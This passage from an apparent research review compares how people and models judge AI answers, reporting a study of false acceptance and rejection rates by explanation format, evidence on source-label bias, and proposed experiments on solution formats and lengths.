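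Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who couldn't easily check the answers themselves. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The error rates below are calculated from the accuracy and recall reported in the paper.

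| What people saw with the answer | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 24% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 35% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 25% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 32% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. These arguments were the only addition that clearly reduced both false acceptances and false rejections, which fits the finding that models benefit from seeing possible objections. But the full reasoning led to the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, because it greatly reduced false rejections while barely raising false acceptances. Each rate is based on about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points mean little.

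The experiment also compared full reasoning with a summary of it, which the *OPV* paper does not do. People were 60% accurate with the full reasoning and 56% with the summary. There is therefore no sign that summaries help people, though the gap is too small to show that they do harm.

### Where they differ

In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), cues about a comment's source biased people more than they biased the models. People and three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the logic of identical comments on news headlines.

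Some models are more sensitive than people to other features, such as hedged wording and Markdown. Zhu and colleagues found that justifications raised the accuracy of the model raters but not of the students.

A successful transfer from models to people, as in Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier game, therefore says little about layouts, summaries or modules.

### Comparisons that nobody has run

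Researchers could run several useful tests with little new material. The six formats in the study by Lim and colleagues are plain text, so the same correct and flawed solutions could be given to automated verifiers. The interactive layouts come from tagged text that labels each fact, step and variable, and a model could read those tags even though it can't use the colours or buttons. Nguyen and colleagues tested similar tags with models solving problems, but not with models checking someone else's solution.

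The modular formats still need to be tested on people. Nobody appears to have measured whether mathematicians find more errors in a modular proof than in the original. A further length experiment should have people and models judge the same correct and wrong answers at several lengths, with the error in each wrong answer unchanged.
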